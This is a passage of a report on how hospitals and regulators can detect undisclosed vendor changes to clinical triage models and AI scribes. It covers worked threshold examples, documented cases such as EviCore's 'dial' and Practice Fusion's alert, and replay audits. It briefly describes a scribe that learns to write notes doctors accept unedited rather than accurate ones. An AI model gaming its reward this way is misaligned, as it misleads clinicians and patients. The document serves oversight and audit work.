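# Detecting undisclosed changes of objective in clinical AI after purchase

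## What can be changed in a clinical AI system after a hospital buys it

Clinical AI systems are programs that use statistical models to help staff care for patients or to handle the resulting paperwork. Hospitals buy many of them from outside companies, which can usually still alter them after the sale. Most alterations are routine maintenance, but some could change a system's objective, meaning what its makers have built or adjusted it to achieve. After an unannounced adjustment, a program bought to find the sickest patients could do more to shorten the queue. A program that drafts clinical notes could start producing notes that support larger bills. Whether a hospital or regulator could notice such changes depends first on what these systems consist of and who can access their components.

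### Triage models and AI scribes

A triage model ranks arriving patients by how urgently they need care. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial model used in three emergency departments of a single US health system. The model uses information that staff record on arrival, namely the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, existing medical problems and means of arrival. It computes the probability that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, the probability of emergency surgery, and the probability of admission. Cut-offs then turn these probabilities into a recommended level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. Patients for whom either of the first two probabilities is high enough are placed in level 1 or 2, and the rest are sorted into levels 3 to 5 by their probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation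 within seconds and may overrule it. Patients at levels 4 and 5 commonly go to a fast track, while those at level 3 tend to wait longest.

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note. KFF Health News described a visit to a practice in Media, Pennsylvania, after which the doctor showed the patient a summary sorted into medical history, examination findings, and an assessment and treatment plan. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) describes scribes as turning conversation into structured notes for documentation "and, eventually, medical billing", so a change in how the scribe writes notes can affect the bill.

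Both kinds of software are now common. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71 percent of US hospitals surveyed used predictive AI within their medical record system in 2024. Among those hospitals, the share using it to simplify or automate billing rose from 36 to 61 percent in a year. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Graetz and a colleague, 2026) examined 2,784 US hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest medical record system. By June 2025, 62.6 percent of them belonged to health systems that had adopted a scribe or were installing one. Three products, DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor, made up more than 80 percent of the installations, so a change to any one of them could affect hundreds of hospitals.

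### Who holds the controls

The vendor usually makes the changes to a clinical AI system after a hospital buys it, mostly for mundane reasons. One product serves many customers, and someone has to fix faults and keep up with new scanners and codes. If the product counts as a medical device, regulators expect its manufacturer to maintain it. Emerging guidance puts the main responsibility for monitoring after sale on the manufacturer or software provider, according to *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review from an expert group hosted by the UK medicines and devices regulator.

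According to *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, Pines and colleagues, 2026), an AI scribe's output depends on speech recognition, a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, often another company's), the vendor's instructions to that model, and the training data. Vendors typically test combinations of these in-house before each release, but how much they tell customers varies widely. The paper, two of whose five authors work for the scribe vendor Suki, concedes that most US care organisations may be unable to test the result themselves.

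Hospitals have some control over the AI they use. According to Chang and colleagues, half of those using predictive AI run some models they developed themselves. But 80 percent use models from their medical record vendor, which is hard to replace. Although 79 percent say they evaluate or monitor models after launch, only 58 percent do so for all or most of them.

### Four explanations for the same symptom

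Suppose the charge nurse notices that the triage model has been marking fewer patients as urgent since the start of the month. This drop could have at least four causes.

The patients, the data or the way staff work can change while the software stays the same, which is called drift. Rotalinti and colleagues divide it into covariate drift (the inputs change), target drift (the outcome becomes more or less common, or staff label it differently) and concept drift (the relation between inputs and outcome changes). In one of their examples, from breast screening, a software update to the mammography equipment slightly altered the images, and the patient recall rate tripled although the AI model reading them had not changed.

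They also use "concept drift" for a manufacturer's deliberate change to the model's operating point, the threshold score above which the system acts. For a hospital, this obscures whether the vendor changed something. A statistician may still have good reason to group deliberate changes with other drift, since the relation between patients and outputs shifts either way. Here, "drift" refers only to cases where the results changed but the system did not.

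The vendor may also have released an update and disclosed it. The scribe company Commure (2025) publishes a changelog with eleven dated releases between 30 June and 1 December 2025, roughly one every two weeks. A disclosed update can still surprise ward staff if none of them read the notice, or if the notice named a feature but left out its effect on patients.

The objective may also have been poor from the day of purchase, and staff may only now have noticed. For example, a model that learned to predict admission will have learned something about bed supply and admission habits as well as illness. *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports a related concern about scribes from a University of Edinburgh review of 27 papers, that vendors' opaque models carry built-in assumptions about what a note should contain. Comparing the system's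 current behavior with its past behavior will not reveal such a fault, because it was there from the start.

A change is covert if the vendor alters the system's cut-offs, training, instructions or settings so that it favours different outputs, and either doesn't announce the change or announces an update without saying which outputs it favours. An unannounced security patch that doesn't affect the outputs is not a covert change.

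These explanations can combine. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, imagine a stroke-triage system whose vendor retrains it because new scanner firmware has altered the images. The drift is real, and the vendor has a legitimate reason to update. But in their example, the updated system recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases flip more often between treatment on site and transfer. An overall measure of accuracy improves slightly, and the change doesn't trigger any regulatory requirement. Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know about the update sends for monitoring a patient who should have gone to a stroke centre.

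### Change, direction and intent

An investigator therefore has three things to establish, and the evidence for one does little for the others.

An investigator can test whether the system changed by sending it the same stored cases as before. Different answers are good evidence of a change, provided the system does not vary at random. To find out what the change favours, the investigator has to look at which outputs changed, in which direction, and who gains as a result. Evidence of whether anyone intended the effect or hid it lies in emails, release approvals, sales documents, contracts and testimony.

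Output data cannot show why a vendor changed a system, however much of it a hospital collects. A vendor might raise a triage threshold because nurses complained of too many false alarms, or because a sales team had promised shorter waits. The system would flag the same patients in either case, so accusing the vendor of deceit requires documents that show its intent. For many purposes, though, the hospital does not need to prove a motive. If it knows that a change makes the system miss urgent patients, it has enough reason to demand the old version back.

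### A threshold change in numbers

A hypothetical hospital sees 1,000 patients a week, of whom 50 need urgent care. Its triage model gives each patient a score and flags those above a threshold. At first it flags 150 patients, including 45 of the 50 who need urgent care. The vendor then raises the threshold, and the model flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 50.

| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
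|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged as urgent | 150 | 100 |
| Urgent patients caught | 45 | 40 |
| Urgent patients missed | 5 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| False alarms | 105 | 60 |
| False alarms as a share of the 950 non-urgent patients | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 30% | 40% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 89% | 93% |

Sensitivity is the share of urgent patients whom the model flags. A false alarm is a flag on a patient who does not need urgent care. The urgent queue has shrunk by a third, and the number of missed urgent patients has doubled. Of the 50 patients who dropped out of the queue, 45 did not need urgent care and five did.

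The routine figures in the bottom half of the table improved, so they are unlikely to alert a hospital to the change. False alarms fell by 43 percent, a larger share of flags were correct, and overall accuracy rose by four points. A vendor could truthfully report all of these improvements in a release note without mentioning the five extra patients.

The most widely quoted measure of such models does not move at all. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the share of non-urgent patients flagged, for every threshold the model could have. The two columns of the table are two points on a single curve. The area under the curve (AUC) has a simple reading. Draw one urgent and one non-urgent patient at random, and the AUC is the probability that the urgent one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

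AUC = P(urgent score > non-urgent score) + ½ P(scores equal)

Raising the threshold doesn't change any patient's score, so the ranking of patients stays the same. The AUC also stays the same, because its formula doesn't include the threshold. A hospital that monitors its model by recomputing the AUC each quarter would not detect the change.

Checking calibration would not reveal a moved threshold either. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 percent of the patients it gives a 20 percent risk need urgent care, and moving the threshold changes no one's stated risk. The vendor could also get the same shorter queue by leaving the threshold alone and scaling all the scores down. The ranking and the AUC would again stay the same, but the model would no longer be well calibrated, because more than 10 percent of the patients with a stated risk of 10 percent would need urgent care.

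Drift can also produce the same queue. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that a shift in the patients can alter how many of them cross a treatment threshold while the model still ranks them correctly. A week with fewer very sick people might also yield 100 flags, so the count alone cannot show whether the system was changed.

Shortening the queue can be worth money, which is a possible motive for changing the tool's objective. In the three departments that Levin and colleagues studied, the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes after the triage tool was introduced, visits rose by 9.6 percent, and revenue over the 180-day study periods rose by $15.4 million. Assuming that about 70 percent of an emergency department's costs are fixed, they estimate that $12.6 million of the increase became operating margin. If costs had risen with every extra visit, the gain would have been $0.9 million.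 These figures need some care because the study was a before-and-after comparison, the parent company of the tool's seller paid for it, and two authors are entitled to royalties on the technology. Still, a vendor can present such figures to a finance director, and they show that the hospital itself may profit from a change that its clinicians would reject.

Hospitals often want speed and accuracy from the same purchase. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul*, a nursing director at UMass Memorial Medical Center says the hospital piloted the triage tool KATE because of long waits, patients leaving before being seen, and concerns about triage accuracy. These are all sound reasons, but they can call for different settings of the tool's decision threshold.

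A limited search of the web and preprints, but not news archives, found no confirmed public case of a vendor covertly retuning a hospital triage model for throughput. The stroke example and the hospital with 1,000 patients are both hypothetical. The closest documented cases, those of the utilization review company EviCore and the medical record vendor Practice Fusion, did not involve hospital triage. It is hard to say how reassuring the lack of confirmed cases is, because the change in the table would pass most of the checks hospitals are likely to run.

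### Where a change can be made, and what trace it leaves

In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices built with generative AI. According to Hall Render's summary, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), these devices may change through their underlying model, prompts, retrieval of reference material, guardrails, the logic that connects the parts, or the user interface. Triage models and scribes have some of these parts and a few others.

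The threshold is the easiest part to alter, since it may be a single number in a settings file. Changing it makes the number of flags rise or fall suddenly on a particular date. If the hospital receives the scores as well as the flags, rerunning stored patient records will produce the same scores as before but different labels, which is strong evidence that the threshold moved. In a tool with several cut-offs, a vendor can change one and leave the rest alone. In the five-level system described above, a vendor could move the border between levels 3 and 4 to send more people to the fast track, without changing levels 1 and 2, where staff are most likely to be watching.

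The vendor can also change the labels or rewards used in training. A model learns to predict whatever label its makers attach to past cases, so replacing "needed intensive care" with "stayed longer than six hours" changes what it predicts. For a language model the equivalent is the reward, the score that training pushes the model to maximise. A scribe rewarded when doctors accept its notes unedited will learn to write notes that doctors accept, which are not always accurate. Either change tends to alter how patients are ranked or how notes are written, so rerunning stored cases gives different scores or text, often in ways that no single rule describes. The AUC may fall or, as in the stroke example, rise. The vendor holds the clearest evidence, its record of which labels and rewards it used. Some products also adapt between releases. In September 2025 Commure announced a feature that continuously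 adapts to clinicians' edits, so two doctors with the same version may get different drafts.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the vendor places before every request and that clinicians normally never see. Adding one sentence to it, such as an instruction to list every chronic condition mentioned and its current status, would alter thousands of notes by the next morning without any change to the model. Changing a note template has a similar effect but is easier to spot, because the headings appear on the page. Both kinds of change show up in the notes as new stock phrases, greater length, or new sections.

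Many AI scribes have a separate layer that reads the finished note and suggests billing codes. The vendor can change which codes this layer suggests, their order, and how strongly it prompts clinicians for missing documentation. The codes can change while the notes stay the same, which can be detected by comparing the two. In June 2025, Commure added coding for hierarchical condition categories, the diagnosis groups that Medicare uses to adjust payments to private health plans. Two weeks later, it added a tool that takes these categories from the patient's problem list after the visit, checks whether the note contains the supporting elements for each, shows which are missing, and runs again once the clinician has added them. The company announced both publicly. Whether such a tool mostly corrects careless records or mostly raises coding intensity (how severe the billed codes are for comparable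 patients) depends on its settings and the people using it.

An AI scribe runs on a foundation model that the vendor may not control. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA lists three sources of change: the device maker's own updates or retraining, continuing evolution of the model, and updates by the third party that developed the foundation model. Hall Render adds that device makers may not be able to see those third-party updates. A hospital could therefore find a change that affects its bills but that nobody at its vendor chose or knew about. Such a change usually appears as small, simultaneous shifts in the output's style, length and pattern of errors. Version names offer limited help, since *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that none of nine model providers published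 enough for an outsider to confirm which version it was serving.

Settings for a single customer are the hardest for a regulator to find. Vendors have good reasons to offer them, and Commure's include site-level preferences, a site-level dictionary and site-specific patient consent. But a switch that affects one hospital may not appear in a general changelog, and a test of the vendor's standard product would miss it. A regulator could look for differences in behavior between hospitals that supposedly run the same version, but these are suggestive at best. Ferrario and Hatherley note that copies of one system can also behave differently across sites because of local data, update schedules or installation choices. The vendor's own configuration log would show whether a setting had been changed for one hospital.

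Unlike the other changes, a change to data logging need not affect the system's outputs. A vendor could keep recordings for longer, copy more of the patient's record with each request, or start using stored conversations for training without changing any triage score or note. Another Commure feature from September 2025 uploads recordings that a clinician had paused, partly so that "valuable recordings don't go unused". Commure announced the feature, and it is useful to a doctor who forgot to press a button. If the company had not disclosed it, replaying stored cases would not have revealed it. The evidence would have been in network traffic, storage records and the software's permissions.

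## Documented cases in insurance, utilization review and medical record software

Companies have adjusted insurance and medical software in ways that served themselves or a paying third party. The evidence in five US cases ranges from a company's own admission to accounts from former employees alone. The review contractor EviCore and the medical record vendor Practice Fusion reportedly hid something from their own customers. The other three companies, the insurers UnitedHealth and Allstate and the wound-care company Vohra, ran the software and decided how to use it, and the people with reason to complain were patients, accident victims or taxpayers.

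### EviCore's "dial"

US insurers often pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets their approval first, a requirement called prior authorization. Many hire utilization review contractors to handle these requests. The largest, EviCore, belongs to the insurer Cigna and serves plans covering about 100 million people. ProPublica and the Capitol Forum investigated the company in 2024, using internal documents, corporate data and dozens of interviews, nearly all of them anonymous.

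When a doctor's office submits a request, an algorithm estimates its chance of approval. Requests that score above a cut-off are approved automatically. The rest go to EviCore's nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue a final denial. Five former employees said that EviCore could move the cut-off, which some insiders called "the dial". Raising it from 75 to 95 percent sends many more requests to human reviewers, where they might be refused.

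Suppose that, of 1,000 requests, 500 score 95 percent or more, 300 score between 75 and 95, and 200 score below 75. Reviewers would refuse 15 percent of the middle group and half of the lowest group. With the cut-off at 75, they see 200 requests and refuse 100. With the cut-off at 95, they see 500 and refuse 145. Raising the cut-off increases denials by 45 percent, although the requests, the medical guidelines and the reviewers are the same.

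EviCore and its critics would disagree about whether the higher cut-off blocked care that patients needed or stopped unnecessary treatments that the lower cut-off had let through. To find out, someone would have to read the files for the 45 extra refusals, because the number of denials doesn't show whether the treatments were necessary.

EviCore had a financial reason to prefer more denials. Under some contracts it takes on the cost of a category of care, such as MRI scans, and keeps or shares any money it does not spend. It also told insurers to expect three dollars in savings for every dollar they paid it. Several former employees said that EviCore sometimes adjusted the dial without its clients' knowledge because the savings looked too small to justify a contract. At other times clients wanted the adjustment. A former employee said that Aetna and Cigna had asked for "high touch" plans,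 which send more cases to review, and insurers facing complaints from doctors could ask for more approvals. Only the adjustments hidden from clients would count as covert changes, and the investigation gives no date, client or cut-off for any of them.

Cigna, responding for EviCore, said that EviCore used algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and that the teams developing them worked separately from the reviewers. This doesn't contradict the former employees, since an algorithm that can only approve requests still determines how many go to human reviewers, who can refuse them. No court has tested the employees' account. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told the reporters that raising or lowering the number of manual reviews did not appear to violate any standard, though he found contracts that reward lower spending troubling.

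An insurer would have found it hard to detect a change to the dial from denial rates alone. One client, Vermont's Medicaid programme, saw slides in 2019 on which the denial rate for cardiac imaging ranged from almost 15 percent in one quarter to 6.1 percent in another. The investigation does not link those swings to the dial. Doctors had also changed what they asked for, and cardiology requests had fallen by 38 percent in little more than a year. If doctors stop sending doubtful requests, or give up on legitimate ones, the denial rate can change even if the cut-off stays the same. The share of requests approved automatically, broken down by procedure, would be a better signal.

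### Staff targets at naviHealth

In May 2020, UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Its customers include UnitedHealth's own insurer, UnitedHealthcare. naviHealth's program nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients. It then estimates how many days the patient will need in a nursing facility and gives a target discharge date.

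Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT obtained internal documents on how staff were to use these estimates. Their 2023 articles appear on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3 percent of the days that the program projected. For 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1 percent. The margin applied to all of a case manager's patients combined, so if the program projected 100 days for ten patients, they could stay about 101 days in total, down from 103 the year before. The two targets may not be strictly comparable, because the 2023 document counted patients who left early and the 2022 document did not mention them.

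A company can tighten such a target without changing the model. Several former employees thought the program was useful and objected only to how managers used it. One said that a tool for estimating the length of a stay had become a deadline with consequences for missing it. If the model stayed the same, rerunning stored cases would have produced identical predictions before and after the targets changed. The evidence would be in the gap between predicted and paid days, which is large for some patients under a loose policy and shrinks towards zero under a strict one.

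A nursing home could measure those gaps if it knew the predictions. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents Medicare patients, told Ross and Herman that her clients never received the program's report and that she often found it only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth said it routinely shared the findings, though not necessarily the report itself, with doctors and patients.

UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth used the tool to deny care or gave employees incentives to do so. It said medical directors made adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson described the 1 percent target as one of several performance measures, based on company-wide data. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said the company fired her for missing her goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. The documents are good evidence that the targets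 existed, but weaker evidence that any particular patient lost care as a result.

Close adherence to the program also began before UnitedHealth's purchase. In June 2019, a year before the purchase, nH Predict projected that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer, a different company, stopped paying on the 17th day. A federal judge later called that decision "at best, speculative".

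### UnitedHealthcare's denial rates

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by its majority staff, drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The staff also obtained figures that insurers did not have to publish. These are the shares of prior authorization requests that UnitedHealthcare initially denied:

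| Type of facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| All three together | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

Over the same period, the company's denial rate for all kinds of care rose from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. Requests for these three kinds of facility were too small a share of the total to change the overall rate much. A regulator watching only that rate, which is public, would have seen almost no change.

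However, the table is poor evidence about nH Predict, because it counts refusals to admit patients, whereas the staff targets concerned how long patients stayed after admission. UnitedHealthcare told the Subcommittee that the program did not make admission decisions. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 described coordinators using the program in hospital to find the "optimal" placement, but the company said the presentation was wrong if it suggested that the program decided admissions.

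In the lawsuit over nH Predict, UnitedHealth submitted a declaration that naviHealth does not use the program for rehabilitation facilities or long-term hospitals, and the court accepted it. Multiplying the denial rates by the number of requests gives roughly 22,000 denials across all three types of facility in 2019 and 74,500 in 2022. Rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals accounted for about two fifths of the increase. If naviHealth did not use the program for them in those years either, the program cannot explain that part of the rise.

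Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing fell from 7.1 percent in 2019 to 6.3 percent in 2022. CVS denied about 19 percent throughout that period. UnitedHealthcare's rate rose from an unusually low level but stayed below that of CVS. The comparison suggests that how an insurer runs its reviews matters at least as much as which contractor it hires, though it doesn't show that UnitedHealthcare's denials were right.

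UnitedHealthcare was also testing other software, including an "auto authorization model" that worked much like EviCore's dial. It approved some requests and set the rest aside for people to review. According to minutes from April 2021, testing had sped up reviews and produced "an increase in adverse determination rate", which the company attributed to finding evidence that the original reviewers had missed. A committee tentatively approved the model the next month and planned to consider later whether to switch some of its rules from automatic decisions to human review. The minutes don't show how much this model contributed to the rates in the table.

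In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited more recent figures, from federal inspectors' data for June 2024. The company denied 12.9 percent of skilled nursing requests that month, slightly more than in 2022. The senators argued that the disparities had lasted or worsened, but the denial rate for rehabilitation facilities was 66 percent, lower than the 71.4 percent of 2022 though still far above the 41 percent average at 16 smaller insurers.

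UnitedHealthcare also reversed 99.7 percent of the skilled nursing denials that patients or providers appealed. This is not an error rate for all denials, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. The "90 percent error rate" often attributed to nH Predict has the same limitation. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) traces the figure to the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were overturned and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At that rate, 20 patients in 10,000 would appeal and 18 would win, which is little evidence about the other 9,980.

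### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, filed the suit with other plaintiffs in November 2023. A judge dismissed several state-law claims but let the contract claims continue. Those claims are based on UnitedHealthcare's statement to its members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict instead.

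In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to supplant doctors' decisions. The company must also produce evaluations and disciplinary records for the staff who recommend how much care to cover. The court did not require the program's data, rules or source code, which it considered irrelevant to the contract claims. That makes sense if the question is who made the decisions, but it means the case may never establish whether anyone retuned the model.

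UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage and objected that some of the plaintiffs' requests for evidence rested on that "faulty premise". In August 2026 it tried to add the filed-rate defence, which the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) describes as generally barring courts from awarding damages that would in effect rewrite a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the amendment.

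The case is still far from a verdict. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected members, and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. At the September hearing, she then extended one deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the rest, so the timetable may slip.

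### Colossus and the choice of past claims

Colossus is a much older program that insurers use to value injury claims, mostly after car accidents. An adjuster enters the injuries, the treatment and any lasting effects. The program applies a large set of rules to score how severe the injuries are, then converts the score into a recommended settlement range. It is an expert system, meaning people wrote its rules, and it does not learn them from data as a modern AI model would.

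The insurer sets the conversion into dollars by "tuning" the program on a sample of its own past settlements. If nine of ten equally severe claims settled for $10,000 and one for $30,000, the average is $12,000. If the insurer leaves out the $30,000 claim, the average falls to $10,000, and the next person with the same injury gets an offer about 17 percent lower, even though the rules for scoring injuries haven't changed. Mark Romano, who had worked with Colossus at Allstate, and Robert Hunter described this kind of selection in *Low Ball*, a 2012 report for the Consumer Federation of America.

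State insurance regulators jointly examined Allstate after years of lawsuits and complaints from consumer advocates. They found that Allstate tuned the Colossus program inconsistently from region to region and supervised the tuning poorly, but they did not find that it systematically underpaid claims. In October 2010 Allstate agreed to pay the states $10 million and change its practices, without admitting wrongdoing. The claim that Allstate tuned Colossus in order to pay less remains an allegation.

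The agreement required Allstate to tell claimants that it might use Colossus, and to adopt a uniform method for choosing the claims used to tune the program. A claimant could hardly have discovered the problem alone, because each claimant saw only their own offer. Adjusters saw only a recommended range and would not have known which past claims it was based on. A regulator with files from several regions could compare the amounts paid for similar injuries and ask to see the claims used for tuning.

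### Practice Fusion's pain alert

Practice Fusion supplied a free, web-based medical record system to thousands of doctors' offices and earned money from advertising and deals with drug companies. In 2016 it added an alert that prompted doctors to record a patient's pain level and make a treatment plan, with opioids among the options. Doctors did not know that Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, had paid Practice Fusion nearly $1 million for the alert.

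The facts of this case are unusually well established because Practice Fusion admitted them in an agreement with federal prosecutors in January 2020. The company had asked Purdue for the payment and told it to expect a return from additional opioid prescriptions. Purdue's marketing staff helped design the alert, which did not fully reflect accepted medical standards. Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to charges that covered the payment.

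Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million in total. Besides the pain alert, the civil part of the settlement covered deals with other drug companies and claims that Practice Fusion had misrepresented what its software could do. The alert appeared more than 230 million times before the company withdrew it in spring 2019, over a year after Allscripts, another record vendor, had bought the business.

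Prosecutors noted that doctors who received the alert prescribed long-acting opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. That comparison doesn't measure the alert's effect, since doctors who treat more people in pain would probably see the alert more often and also prescribe more. The correspondence about what Purdue was buying is stronger evidence of the alert's objective.

The alert used no AI, only a simple rule that made it appear when a patient's record met certain conditions. Yet of the five cases, this one comes closest to what a hospital should worry about, because a vendor changed a product already in use and presented the change as clinical help without revealing whom it favoured. A careful practice could have spotted part of this by comparing the alert with published pain guidelines, or by tracking its own opioid prescriptions before and after July 2016, but neither check would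 have revealed the payment. Federal investigators, who had first demanded documents from Practice Fusion in 2017, obtained evidence of the payment through further demands and subpoenas.

### Vohra's billing software

Vohra Wound Physicians sends doctors to treat wounds in nursing homes across the United States and bills Medicare for their work. Much of that work is debridement, the removal of dead or unhealthy tissue from a wound. Medicare pays more for cutting the tissue out surgically than for removing it by simpler means.

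According to the Department of Justice's *United States Files False Claims Act Complaint Against Vohra Wound Physicians Management*, the government sued the company in April 2025 for allegedly programming its own medical record software to bill debridements as surgery even when they were not surgical. The software allegedly also added the billing code Modifier 25 to charges for examinations, whether or not it applied. Medicare's payment for surgery already includes an examination, and the modifier is for a separate examination that qualifies for its own fee.

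According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the complaint alleges that the software gave doctors no way to distinguish surgical from non-surgical debridement, and that it inserted descriptions of procedures that the treating doctor had neither written nor reviewed. An auditor comparing the bill with the note could therefore have found that they matched. The complaint also alleges that Vohra told its doctors the software would take care of the coding, and that managers set revenue-based targets for the number of debridements and pressed doctors to meet them.

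The alleged upcoding came from fixed rules that the company had apparently built into its software on purpose. The complaint covers conduct from 2017 onwards, and neither account of it mentions an earlier version without these rules, so replaying old cases would not have exposed the problem.

Vohra and its owner settled in November 2025 for $45 million. The Department of Justice's *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M* notes that the claims are only allegations and that liability has not been determined. For five years, Vohra must pay an independent organisation to review both its billing claims and its health IT systems. Reviewing the systems matters because bills and notes might look consistent if the same software produced both.

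### How the cases came to light

| Case | Type of software | Was it retuned? | What exposed it | Standing of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EviCore | Predictive AI with a movable cut-off | Yes, according to former staff | Former staff and internal documents | Reported, not tested in court |
| nH Predict | Predictive algorithm | Not shown; staff targets tightened | Former staff and leaked documents, then Senate and court demands | Targets documented; misuse alleged and denied |
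| Colossus | Written rules, tuned on past claims | Yes, by the insurer | Lawsuits and a regulators' examination | Poor control of tuning found; no wrongdoing admitted |
| Practice Fusion | Simple alert rule | Yes, the vendor added an alert | Federal demands for documents | Admitted |
| Vohra | Fixed billing rules | No, apparently built in | Federal investigation focused on billing patterns | Alleged; settled without a finding of liability |

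EviCore's dial is just a threshold, and the label "AI" for the company comes partly from ProPublica's description and partly from publicity. *Ban Prior Authorization* (Garden-Monheit and Freer, 2026), a brief from an advocacy group, quotes a description of the company as using "advanced predictive AI algorithms".

As far as the public accounts show, no customer uncovered any of these cases by testing the software's outputs. Insiders or documents supplied the decisive evidence about EviCore, nH Predict and Practice Fusion. This pattern may partly reflect which cases become public, since a hospital that notices a suspicious change in its figures can complain to the vendor and get it reversed without anyone outside hearing of it. The pattern is also consistent with how hard it is to prove a purpose from outputs. Internal company records documented the targets at naviHealth and Purdue's payment,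 but neither would have shown up in a sample of test cases.

Billing data was most useful in the Vohra case. Hooper Lundy says the investigation centred on an apparently obvious anomaly, that Vohra had coded every debridement as the most invasive and expensive kind. Medicare could see this because it received all the bills. Vohra's client nursing homes did not submit those bills, and Hooper Lundy thinks they would have struggled to uncover the problem. Medicare would also have found it harder to detect a scheme that coded only one extra debridement in ten as surgery, and AI scribes could shift bills that gradually.

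Published denial rates are hard to interpret. Arkansas requires companies to disclose them, and ProPublica found that EviCore had turned down almost 20 percent of requests there, in full or in part, since 2021, compared with about 7 percent for Medicare Advantage plans in 2022. But EviCore specialises in costly procedures, where an honest reviewer might also refuse more requests. A sudden rise in EviCore's denial rate for the same procedures and the same insurer would be better evidence that the cut-off had changed.

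An insurer that used EviCore could probably have detected a large change in the threshold for automatic approval from outputs alone, if it received a record of which requests the algorithm had approved automatically. A medical practice could have seen that Practice Fusion's alert steered doctors towards opioids, but not why. With nH Predict, the customer, an insurer, already knew when it stopped paying, while a nursing home would have needed the predicted discharge dates to compare with the dates payment stopped. With Colossus, the customer tuned the software itself.

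## Replaying a fixed set of cases to a triage model

A hospital can detect changes in its triage model by keeping a fixed collection of past cases, called an audit set, sending them to the model at intervals, and comparing the new outputs with the old ones. This procedure, called replay, requires only black-box access, meaning the hospital can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the model or its settings.

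Because a replay uses the same cases each time, a flu season or a new scanner cannot explain a difference in the outputs. Without fixed cases, such explanations are hard to rule out. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT*, researchers measured a detector of lung clots in two periods, on different scans. Sensitivity rose from 84.6 to 90.9 percent, and they suggested that the algorithm might have adapted to feedback. But the second batch of scans may have been easier. The algorithm had processed only 46 scans in the first period and 40 in the second, and the percentages would fit 11 of 13 clots found in the first and 10 of 11 in the second.

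Replay can also clear the vendor of changing the model. In the breast screening case described earlier, new mammography software tripled the recall rate. Replaying stored images would have given the same recalls as before, suggesting that the new images caused the increase, not a change to the AI model.

### A calcium score that dropped

Most published comparisons of two versions on the same cases come from medical imaging, where hospitals already store the inputs as files. University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center uses an AI tool that reads chest scans taken for lung cancer screening and estimates the calcium in the heart arteries, a sign of heart disease. Carey reports in *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* that the vendor replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4 across the system and promoted the new version's "enhanced diagnostic performance" and better detection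 of stents. The vendor made the update under the framework for predetermined change control plans, which let a maker make changes that the FDA has authorised in advance.

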